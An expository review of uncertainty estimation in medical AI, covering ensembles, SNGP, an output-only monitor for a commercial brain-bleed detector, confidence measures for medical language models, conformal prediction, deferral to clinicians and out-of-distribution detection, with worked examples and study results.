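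An ensemble trained on one hospital's records captures little of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of method, measurements and hospital. In the ovarian cancer models of Barreñada and colleagues, with 10,000 training patients, varying these along with the training sample spread a woman's risk estimates about ten times as widely as varying the sample alone. The kidney-injury models of Davis and colleagues all came to overestimate risk despite their different designs, so disagreement between them might not have revealed the drift. A method based on distance from the training data may also miss such drift, because the inputs can still resemble that data.

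Blattmann and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimates are useful even without a shift. They compared an ensemble of 500 networks, a Bayesian neural network and an SNGP on the records of 7,664 men with prostate cancer from a US screening trial, 536 of whom died of the disease within 13 years. The first two methods have what they call implicit priors: developers choose starting weights or a prior over weights, and hope that the predictions behave sensibly. With the SNGP, developers specify explicitly how predictions should behave far from the data.

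The methods performed almost identically on the usual measures, with AUCs of 0.857 to 0.863 and an expected calibration error of 0.011 for each. But when the team sorted the men by each method's epistemic uncertainty, the SNGP's predictions got worse as uncertainty rose, as they should, while those of the ensemble and the Bayesian network got better. A clinic that used either of these two methods to select the most uncertain men for review would have selected those whose predictions least needed it.

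They explain that the training error hardly changes when a probability near 0 or 1 moves even closer to that limit, so members can differ widely in their log odds there with almost no penalty. The study approximates the variance of these log odds as proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 13 times as large at a risk of 2% as at 50%. Most of these men were at low risk and had correct predictions, but the estimated uncertainty of those predictions was high. On artificial data, where the team varied the number of training cases and the randomness of the outcomes separately, the SNGP's uncertainty increased as training cases became scarcer, while that of the other two mostly increased with the randomness.

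This is a good argument for methods that account for distance, but it doesn't yet prove that they work after a move to another hospital, because the men in the test and training groups came from the same trial. Blattmann and colleagues don't claim a final ranking. In earlier work on predicting delirium and death in hospital, the same Leipzig group found that SNGP recognised unfamiliar patients better than ensembles did.

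Monte Carlo dropout did well in a test on a real shift over time. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) describes a network trained on successive quarters of Mexican COVID-19 records. The researchers flagged any later case whose uncertainty exceeded the training period's 95th percentile. Performance on unflagged cases was higher and stayed almost constant over time, and most of the errors were in flagged cases.

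Such a threshold flags about 5% of patients when nothing has changed. As the patients change, it may flag many more, so accuracy among the rest can stay steady while clinicians have more and more patients to review. The result also doesn't show that the score measures a lack of knowledge. Any model makes many errors on patients whose odds are close to even, and these patients may also account for much of the spread. This hardly matters for deciding whom to review today, but it matters a lot if a hospital treats the score as a reason to collect new data and retrain.

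### A monitor for models that hospitals cannot open

All these methods need the model's training data, its weights or some control over how it runs, but a hospital that buys an AI product usually receives only the product's output. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which they built at Stanford to work without this access. It monitors software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans.

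The monitor checks an FDA-cleared commercial product that detects bleeds on scans. It consists of five neural networks of different designs, all trained for the same task on 18,370 scans from a public competition. Each network gives a yes or no for the new scan, and the software counts how many of the five match the product's answer. Agreement therefore ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The team tested the monitor with the product on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a bleed.

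| | All five networks agreed with the product | At least one disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Product wrong | 138 | 454 |

The product was right on 91% of the scans where all the networks agreed and on 65% of the rest, so agreement helps indicate whether a prediction is correct. The networks mostly agreed on large bleeds and clearly normal brains. They disagreed on faint bleeds and on things that resemble blood on a scan, such as calcium deposits or tumours.

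Fang and colleagues used the count to warn radiologists when to have less confidence in the product's result. The warning appears if the product reports a bleed and at most two of the five networks agree, or if it reports no bleed and all five networks find one. The team estimated the effect by assuming, optimistically, that radiologists always read flagged scans correctly. They also set the thresholds partly from the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

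For scans on which the product reported a bleed, reviewing the flagged ones improved accuracy by 11% relative to the product alone at a bleed prevalence of 15%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.45%. For scans that the product called clear, Fang and colleagues found a net benefit only at a prevalence of 30%. At 5%, accuracy rose by 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%, which they count as a loss. That seems too harsh, because many hospitals might accept between three and four unnecessary second looks for each missed bleed found.

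The more serious problem is that the product and the networks can make the same errors. The product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and in 117 of those cases (22%) all five networks missed the bleed too. In this sample, 12% of the scans that the product and all five networks classified as clear contained a bleed. Where 15% of patients have bleeds, the figure would be about 3%. Models with different designs can still make the same mistakes, and because the vendor doesn't disclose its training data, outsiders don't know whether the product was trained on the same public scans as the networks.

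The monitor is also vulnerable to distribution shift. About 41% of its training scans showed bleeds. When the team simulated a clinic where 5% of patients have bleeds, an ensemble of small networks trained on a twentieth of the data detected the product's errors better than large networks trained on all of it. The team suspects that the large networks had fitted the 41% rate too closely. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, and that each new use needs its own labelled scans.

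These results support automating the response to disagreement between models more than the response to agreement. When models disagree, software can request a second look without anyone's permission, because a false alarm takes a few minutes. Fang and colleagues also suggest that full agreement could let radiologists feel surer about more than half of all scans. But if that leads radiologists to look less carefully, they may overlook the bleeds that all six models missed.

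### Confidence measures for medical language models

A language model writes an answer in words, and researchers use four main substitutes for a predicted probability.

*Stated confidence* is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model gives with its answer when prompted. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) also lists prompts that ask for three candidate answers with a probability for each, or for a verbal expression of certainty that software converts to a number. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), stated confidence is the most practical measure because it needs no access to the model's internals, but it is poorly calibrated unless developers train the model further. ConfTuner, one such training method, penalises the squared gap between confidence and correctness, so it penalises large misstatements more than small ones.

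*Token probability* is the probability that a language model computes for each possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, as it produces text. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probability of the letter the model chose. This takes almost no extra computation, but not all vendors make the probabilities available.

Averaging token probabilities can mislead for longer answers. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", that the model wrote in five tokens. Only the first token, "Ant", was uncertain, because it made the other four very predictable. The average over the five tokens was 0.754, which suggests fairly high confidence. If a first token has probability 0.2 and the next four have probability 0.9 each, the average is 0.76, but the probability of the whole phrase is 0.13.

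In *sample agreement*, the software asks the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and counts how often the most common answer appears. This works well for multiple-choice questions but less well for free text, where "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would count as different answers.

*Semantic entropy* solves that problem by first grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If P(C) is the share of answers in group C, the semantic entropy is −Σ P(C) log P(C), summed over the groups. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* credits the idea to Farquhar and colleagues.

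Token probability was clearly better than stated confidence at separating correct answers from wrong ones in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025). The study put 2,522 US medical licensing questions to nine models from 2024 or earlier. For GPT-4o, the AUC, which is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, was about 0.70 with stated confidence and 0.87 with token probability. For Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, it was 0.51 and 0.71. All the models stated high confidence almost regardless of whether they were right. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports that GPT-4o stated a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 for 67 of its 71 wrong answers on a Chinese nursing examination. Token probability can also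 be overconfident, though less so. In the US test, it rounded to 100% for 13% of GPT-4o's wrong answers.

Newer models look better calibrated on examination questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 questions across 20 specialties. The expected calibration error of stated confidence was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate but ranked fifth of six on calibration. The average error across models ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

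Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may still not distinguish its mistakes from its correct predictions. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5 at this task.

Good calibration on text also fails to carry over to images. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases and collected 20 answers to each. The calibration error of the first stated confidence was 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.18 for GPT-5, several times what Boie and colleagues had measured for the same models. The prompts differed, but the error was probably higher mainly because accuracy fell much further than confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 89% of the examination questions correctly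 and 49% of the ultrasound cases. A temperature or other correction fitted on the examination questions would have been far too weak for the ultrasound cases.

Han and colleagues also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of the 20 answers that gave an option by the average confidence stated in those answers. They used the highest score. If 12 answers are A with an average confidence of 80% and 8 are B with an average of 90%, A scores 48 and B scores 36.

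| Model | Accuracy, first answer | AUC, first stated confidence | AUC, share of commonest answer | AUC, combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

With only 94 cases, most of the differences within a row are too small to trust. Han and colleagues also devised the combined score on these same cases, so it needs testing on new ones. Repeated sampling is slow. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to give one answer and about 29 minutes to give 20, though about ten answers were enough for stable results. None of these models is from 2026, so the figures may not hold for current models.

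### Why a consistent error escapes sampling

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, asking each question 15 times, and discarded the questions with high semantic entropy. The maximum entropy was 1.18, because they used base-10 logarithms. With the stricter of their two cut-offs, 0.3, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on the remaining 499, according to the paper's breakdown, though the abstract gives 63.8%.

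Even the stricter cut-off is quite lenient. If 9 of the 15 answers name one diagnosis and 6 name another, the entropy is 0.29 and the question passes.

The filter did worst on questions that asked what was abnormal in an image, where a doctor would most need it. GPT-4.1 got 12.8% of these 125 questions right. Only 31 passed the filter, and although its answers to those were consistent, 9.7% of them, or about three, were right. In another case, GPT-4o wrongly called an image a "noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of exactly zero.

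Sampling catches what *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls confabulation, in which a model doesn't know the answer and gives an arbitrary one that changes from one attempt to the next. But the samples all come from the same model, so their frequencies reflect the probability the model assigns to an answer, not the probability that the answer is correct. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.97, all 15 samples will agree on it 63% of the time. Drawing a thousand samples would only measure the 0.97 more precisely. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only reported symptom is a fever. The cause could be influenza, a cold or pneumonia, but the model has seen so much influenza that it gives that answer nearly every time and therefore appears certain.

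In a comparison of 27 confidence measures on three sets of cases, many that worked on one set failed on another. With Llama 3.1, the entropy of the token probabilities had an AUC of 0.77 on licensing-examination cases but 0.50, no better than chance, on synthetic patient dialogues.

The paper's own method, MedConf, uses information from outside the model. Software retrieves reference passages about the proposed diagnosis, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms. The model then marks each symptom as supported or contradicted by what the patient has said, or as missing. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, a diagnosis of appendicitis gets a confidence of 30 out of 100 because several decisive symptoms are missing. On the synthetic dialogues with Llama 3.1, MedConf's AUC was 0.13 above the average of the 27 other measures, though that average includes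 some very weak ones. The same language model still writes the symptom list and judges the match, so the check can miss the model's own errors about the disease.

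## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee, and deferral to a clinician

None of the scores described so far comes with a known error rate. *Conformal prediction* provides one by having the software give a set of possible answers for each patient. The hospital chooses the *coverage*, which is the share of patients whose set contains the true answer. The sets achieve that coverage provided that new patients resemble those used to set up the method.

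### Building a prediction set

The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It leaves the trained model unchanged and needs a calibration sample, meaning patients with known diagnoses whom the model never saw in training. With n = 99 such patients and a tolerated error rate α of 10%, it works as follows:

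1. For each calibration patient, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. The resulting score is high when the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new patient, compute the same score for every possible diagnosis, and keep the diagnoses that score at or below the cutoff.

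Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a breathless patient 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 10% for a lung clot and 5% for asthma, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new patient from the other 99, the new patient's score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. In 90 of those positions, it is at or below the cutoff. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, ignoring ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This holds for any model, even a badly calibrated or inaccurate one, but a poor model produces larger, less useful sets. The score can also be based on other measures, such as disagreement within an ensemble.

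The argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the 100 patients would give an equally probable dataset. A new scanner or a new kind of patient breaks this assumption. Counting several coughs from one person as independent cases can also break it, and *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* warns that this can give misleading coverage.

### What the average leaves out

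The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn, but most hospitals draw one sample and keep using it. With 99 calibration cases, about 6% of samples would give a true coverage below 85%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a classifier of colon tissue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. With 10 cases, 19% of samples gave coverage below 85%, and coverage this low disappeared only at 200 cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

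The 90% is also an average over patients. Coverage is exactly 90% if the sets always contain the correct diagnosis for nine-tenths of patients and never do for the other tenth. Rarer conditions tend to get lower coverage. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, met their overall target on photographs of seven skin conditions, but coverage was above the target for harmless moles and below it for melanoma.

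The usual remedy is a separate cutoff for each group. For groups known in advance, such as age bands, the software runs the procedure separately within each band. A new patient's true diagnosis isn't known yet, so when the groups are diagnoses, the software compares the score for each candidate diagnosis with a cutoff computed only from past patients who had that diagnosis. Both methods guarantee coverage within every group, again assuming exchangeability.

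Each group then needs its own calibration sample. At a 10% error rate, a group with fewer than nine cases gets no usable cutoff, so its prediction sets must include every possible label. A stable cutoff takes hundreds of cases, and stricter error targets take more. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three medical imaging tasks. It could certify a 5% limit in two of them and a 1% limit in none, because there were too few severe cases to certify the limit even if the model made no errors on them. The standard binomial calculation requires 299 severe cases with no errors for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and testing several claims at once requires more.

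A hospital can also set separate cutoffs for the wrong groups. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted death in intensive care from the records of 106,488 patients at 82 US hospitals, with separate cutoffs for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. For one model, coverage at unseen hospitals was 89.5%, almost exactly the 90% target. But only 16.1% of the patients who died had "death" in their prediction set. Fewer than 11% of all patients died, so always predicting survival would also have given close to 90% coverage.

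The same experiment shows that recalibrating a model under a conformal layer can greatly change coverage of one outcome, even when the cutoffs are recomputed. When You and colleagues multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by 4 and recomputed the cutoffs, coverage of the deaths rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by 4, it fell to 2.4%. Neither rescaling would have changed the AUC, and overall coverage moved by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

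Setting cutoffs jointly by predicted risk and outcome raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8%. But it left 63.7% of patients with a set containing both "survives" and "dies", which gives a clinician no information about the outcome.

### Coverage at a new hospital

Coverage often falls sharply when a hospital uses cutoffs computed elsewhere. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, graded diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, computing the cutoffs on images from one Indian dataset and testing them on two others. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) did the same for chronic kidney disease, and *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* did so for deaths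 from sepsis. All figures below are for a 90% coverage target.

| Task | Coverage on similar data | Coverage on outside data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eye disease, second Indian dataset | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Eye disease, Messidor-2 dataset (different network and score) | 92.0% | 63.2% |
| Kidney disease | about 97% | 22% to 25% |
| Death from sepsis | 89.5% | 88.2% |

The sepsis result shows that moving a model to a new setting is not always harmful. It also shows how hard the effect is to predict, since that model went from one hospital system to a large multicentre database.

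In the second Indian dataset, coverage of severe eye disease was 30.2%. Severe cases made up about 5% of the training images but 18% of the new ones, so the grade that the sets covered worst had also become more common. Hasan and colleagues then required each set to be an unbroken range of grades, such as "moderate to severe". This raised coverage of severe disease to 71.0%, and the average set grew from 1.39 grades to 1.87. Part of the gain occurs because a range that spans the middle of the scale will usually include the second-highest grade.

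Falling coverage is a clear signal of distribution shift, but it can't be computed until the true diagnoses are known. The kidney-disease study nevertheless treats it as an immediate signal. At the time of the prediction, a clinician sees the size of the set, which gave no warning in this study. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of the outside patients, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

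Recalibrating on new local cases usually restores coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on slides from three clinics and found that coverage failed at two others. It also failed on slides from the original clinics when they changed only the proportion of tumours. Recomputing the cutoff on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* likewise used 1,000 outside images of blood cells and got 90.2% coverage at a 90% target and 94.6% at a 95% target. This approach requires experts to label 1,000 images at every site, and again after every important change.

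Pooling several hospitals does not avoid this drawback. With separate cutoffs, You and colleagues brought coverage closer to the target in both patient groups when they pooled the test hospitals. Within each hospital, most of the gain disappeared, and for one model coverage moved further from the target, though this could be chance. In pooled results, one hospital's excess coverage can cancel another's shortfall.

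### Reweighting the calibration cases

When labels from the new hospital are missing, software can reweight the old calibration cases. Each case gets the weight w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x), which is how many times as common such a patient is at the new hospital as at the old one. The software then sorts the scores as before and adds up the weights, starting from the smallest score, until it reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the new patient's own.

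Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a calibration sample that is half infants and half adults, for a hospital where 5% of patients are infants. Each infant's weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult's is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, usually measured as (Σw)²/Σw², so 1,000 cases weighted this way are equivalent to about 550 equally weighted ones.

This weighting needs only the new patients' inputs, so it could run unattended from the first day. But the guarantee holds only if the weights are correct and the shift is pure covariate shift, where the risk for a given input stays the same. The weights are hard to estimate when there are hundreds of inputs, and they cannot make up for a kind of patient missing from the old sample. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested weighting on a pancreatic cancer classifier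 applied to a new group of patients. Coverage was 84.7% both with and without weights, against a target of 95%. For label shift, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend weighting by diagnosis, which requires knowing how common each diagnosis is at the new site.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A hospital that learns outcomes as it goes can correct the cutoff from its own mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The software keeps a working error rate, α_t, which it uses in place of α to choose the cutoff for patient t. Once the outcome is known, it updates the rate:

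α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a 10% target, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger or leaves it the same, and each success raises α_t by 0.0005. If α_t falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer, so it cannot miss.

Because of that floor, the method needs no assumption about how patients change. Over T patients, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ). Starting from α₁ = 0.1, this bound is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 patients. The same proof gives a tighter limit on having too many misses, which is the dangerous direction. The number of misses is never more than 21 above 10% of the number of patients.

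*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, since it holds only on average over the stream of data. It doesn't guarantee that any particular patient's set will contain the correct answer. The software could satisfy it by giving nine of every ten patients a set of every possible answer and the tenth an empty set. It could also leave out the correct answer for every patient with a disease that affects one in twenty, provided the other patients' sets contained the correct answer often enough. After a sudden change, the software could miss 23 patients in a row before α_t fell from 0.1 to below zero. If a run of easy patients had first raised α_t to 0.3, it could miss 67 in a row.

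To guard against that last risk, a hospital could keep the calibration sample fixed and cap α_t at its approved starting value. The software could then widen the sets without permission, and later undo its own widening, but could never make them narrower than the ones a person had approved. The limit of 21 extra misses would still hold, but more sets would be too large to help.

Even without the restriction, wide sets are a drawback. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested ordinary conformal prediction on business records from the COVID-19 period, and coverage on later data ranged from 12% to 100%. The adaptive method restored average coverage, but the sets became much less informative.

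The update also needs each outcome promptly. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock prices, where the outcome is known the next day. A hospital that predicts death within 30 days for 50 patients a day will have issued about 1,500 prediction sets before it can use the first complete outcome to adjust the cutoff. The method is therefore much better suited to predicting the findings on a scan that a radiologist reads within the hour than to predicting five-year cancer risk.

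### Passing cases to a clinician

In *deferral*, or selective prediction, the model gives a single answer when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case to a clinician. Developers choose the confidence threshold from a curve that plots the error rate on answered cases against the share of cases answered. Lowering the threshold lets the model answer more cases, but if the confidence score is useful, it also raises the error rate among them.

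Choosing the threshold directly from the curve is too optimistic, because the model answers few cases at strict thresholds. One error in 40 answers and five in 200 are both error rates of 2.5%, but the 95% upper limits on the true rate are about 11% and 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore start from the strictest threshold and relax it while the upper limit stays below the target. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the accuracy they could guarantee this way eventually fell as the model answered fewer cases. For the tumour detector, they needed far more than 1,000 calibration images to benefit from deferring more than 40% of cases.

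Some developers instead use prediction sets and let the model answer whenever the set has one member, a practice Mehrtens and colleagues argue against. Suppose 10% of patients get a single wrong answer and the other 90% get a set containing both "benign" and "malignant". Coverage is 90%, even though every answer the model gives on its own is wrong.

The sepsis study shows a milder version of this problem. Its reported error rate was 10.5% with conformal prediction and 34.6% for the same model without it. But 29.4% of patients had a prediction set containing both outcomes, which can never count as an error. Among patients who got a single answer, 14.8% of answers were wrong, rising to about 19% in the outside database. A clinician who read the 90% target as the reliability of a single answer would have overestimated that reliability in both datasets.

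The share of patients whose prediction set contained both outcomes, which the study flags for clinicians to review, also rose in the outside database, from 29.4% to 38.6%. Software can withhold an answer without anyone's permission, since the patient then gets the care they would have had without the model. But clinicians have to review the deferred cases, and that work grows when the hospital's patients change, which may be when staff are busiest. Deferral improves decisions only if clinicians do better on the deferred cases than the model would have. These cases are often hard for people too, and neither Hasan and colleagues nor You and colleagues tested their sets with clinicians.

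### How clinicians use uncertainty information

Some clinicians would welcome a model that abstains. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

There is little evidence on how clinicians respond when shown how certain an AI is. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that tested this. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because they stopped checking the AI's advice. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

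Wrong AI advice seems to mislead clinicians. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy. The study did not test displaying uncertainty, but its results give a reason to withhold a doubtful answer rather than show it with a caveat.

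Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, argues that a confidence figure alone is hard to act on, because a surgeon also wants to know whether the doubt comes from a poor image or from a lack of similar patients. The paper does not test this claim experimentally, but it is plausible, since a surgeon can repeat a poor scan.

*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with sets that several experts had drawn up for the same cell images, and found that the software's sets usually contained the right class but often added unlikely ones. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory does not establish how a person should best use a prediction set. A surgeon who operates on ovarian tumours when the risk of cancer is at least 10% can compare a calibrated probability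 with that threshold. The set "benign or malignant" could mean a risk of 8% or 60%, so the surgeon would still need the probability for this decision.

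## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A confidence score or prediction set can look normal for a patient the model has no basis for judging, as happened with the kidney-disease models above. A separate check can compare each new scan or record with the training data before anyone relies on the prediction. Researchers call a case unlike the training data *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Developers can set the threshold without OOD examples, for instance by choosing one that flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Researchers compare scoring methods by their AUC, which here is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen OOD input as less familiar than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC below 0.5 means that the method tends to rate OOD inputs as more familiar than ordinary ones.

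### Far cases, near cases and altered images

*CLASP* (2026) tests detectors on chest X-rays, among other images. It treats normal X-rays and those showing pneumonia as ordinary. Photographs of everyday objects serve as *far* cases, though in a hospital a far case is more likely to be an X-ray of the wrong body part. X-rays with some other finding are *near* cases. They look much like the training images, but the correct answer isn't among the model's options.

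*CLASP* also includes children's chest X-rays, which may show a disease that was in the training data but look unlike the training images. A new scanner, a ruler beside a mole or smoke in a surgical video can also make images look different from those used in training. The model may still answer these cases correctly, so rejecting all of them would discard correct predictions.

Whether an input counts as OOD also depends on the model's task. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) adopt the view that a change matters only if it affects something relevant to that task. For example, a new background matters to a model that classifies scenes but not to one that identifies the object in the foreground.

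### Scores from the model's output

The score that requires the least computation is the *maximum softmax probability*, max p_k, which is the probability the model assigns to its most probable diagnosis. A low value triggers the flag. However, as described earlier for extreme laboratory values, the probability can stay high far from all the training data, so the flag can miss unfamiliar inputs. *Trust Issues* (2020) found that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar patients in medical records.

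Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, measured how badly detection can fail in intensive care. They multiplied one value in a patient's record by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a mistake in units might. With a simple neural network, the AUC for detecting the altered records was 0.41, 0.27 and 0.14 respectively. The network tended to be more confident when the multiplier was larger.

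The *energy score* uses the numbers z₁ to z_K before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

E(x) = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

An input is flagged when its energy is high. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the z's, whereas energy also depends on their size. If a model gives two diagnoses z's of 12 and 4 for one patient and 8 and 0 for another, it is 99.97% confident in both cases, but the energies are about −12 and −8, so the second patient is more likely to be flagged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested the energy score on a network trained on everyday photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the softmax score missed 51% of OOD images on average and the energy score missed 33%.

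They argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. But training doesn't determine the energy's overall level. Adding 3 to every z for one patient lowers the energy by 3 without changing the probabilities or the training error. An unfamiliar patient can therefore have low energy too. In the test with records multiplied by 1,000, the energy score's AUC was also 0.14.

### Distances inside the network

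Other scores use the features h(x), the list of numbers that one of the network's hidden layers computes from an input. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, developers calculate the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c of the features for the training patients with each diagnosis c. The score is the distance to the nearest diagnosis:

D(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ_c⁻¹ adjusts for how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A shift of 5 in the first adds 25 to the score, while the same shift in the second adds only 0.25. This weighting is sensible if variation in the second feature is harmless, but it makes OOD inputs that differ mainly in that feature harder to detect.

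In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors noticed ink marks in photographs of skin lesions when the networks had been trained on images without ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which doesn't. Colour differences lay mostly in directions where the training features already varied a lot, so the score gave them little weight. Accuracy was also lower on images with the overlooked ink than on ordinary images, by 9 percentage points for black ink and 20 for purple.

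The team repeated the experiment on chest X-rays to check that the model's task caused the effect. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the Mahalanobis score detected added bright squares better than dark ones. When the team darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares were easier to detect than bright ones.

The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from the new input's features to those of the kth closest training example, ‖h(x) − h_(k)‖. It suits groups with irregular shapes because it doesn't summarise each diagnosis by a mean and a covariance matrix, but a patient with a rare, correctly recorded combination of features will also have distant neighbours. In the skin-lesion test, its AUC was about 0.86 for red ink and 0.70 for dissimilar colours.

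Both distances can detect only differences that the network has learned to represent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The task had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score's AUC was 0.54. A disease that differs from the known ones only in details the network has ignored would cause the same problem.

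### Likelihood and reconstruction error

Developers can also train a second model on ordinary inputs. A *generative model* may estimate the probability density p(x) of each input, with −log p(x) as the OOD score. An *autoencoder* compresses an input into a few numbers and rebuilds it as x̂. Its score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², which should be large for inputs unlike its training data.

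A density model can assign a high likelihood to an atypical input. Suppose a record contains 1,000 independent measurements, each following a standard bell curve. The most likely record is exactly average on every measurement, but hardly any real patient comes close to that. If a software fault replaced every value with the average, a perfectly accurate density model would give the resulting record the highest possible likelihood. For images, Anthony and colleagues cite evidence that a large background can dominate the likelihood, so an OOD image may receive a higher likelihood than ordinary ones.

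Reconstruction error has different weaknesses. An autoencoder may rebuild a simple but unfamiliar image well, so the error is low. Because the error adds up over the whole image, a small lesion may contribute little to it even if the autoencoder erases the lesion completely.

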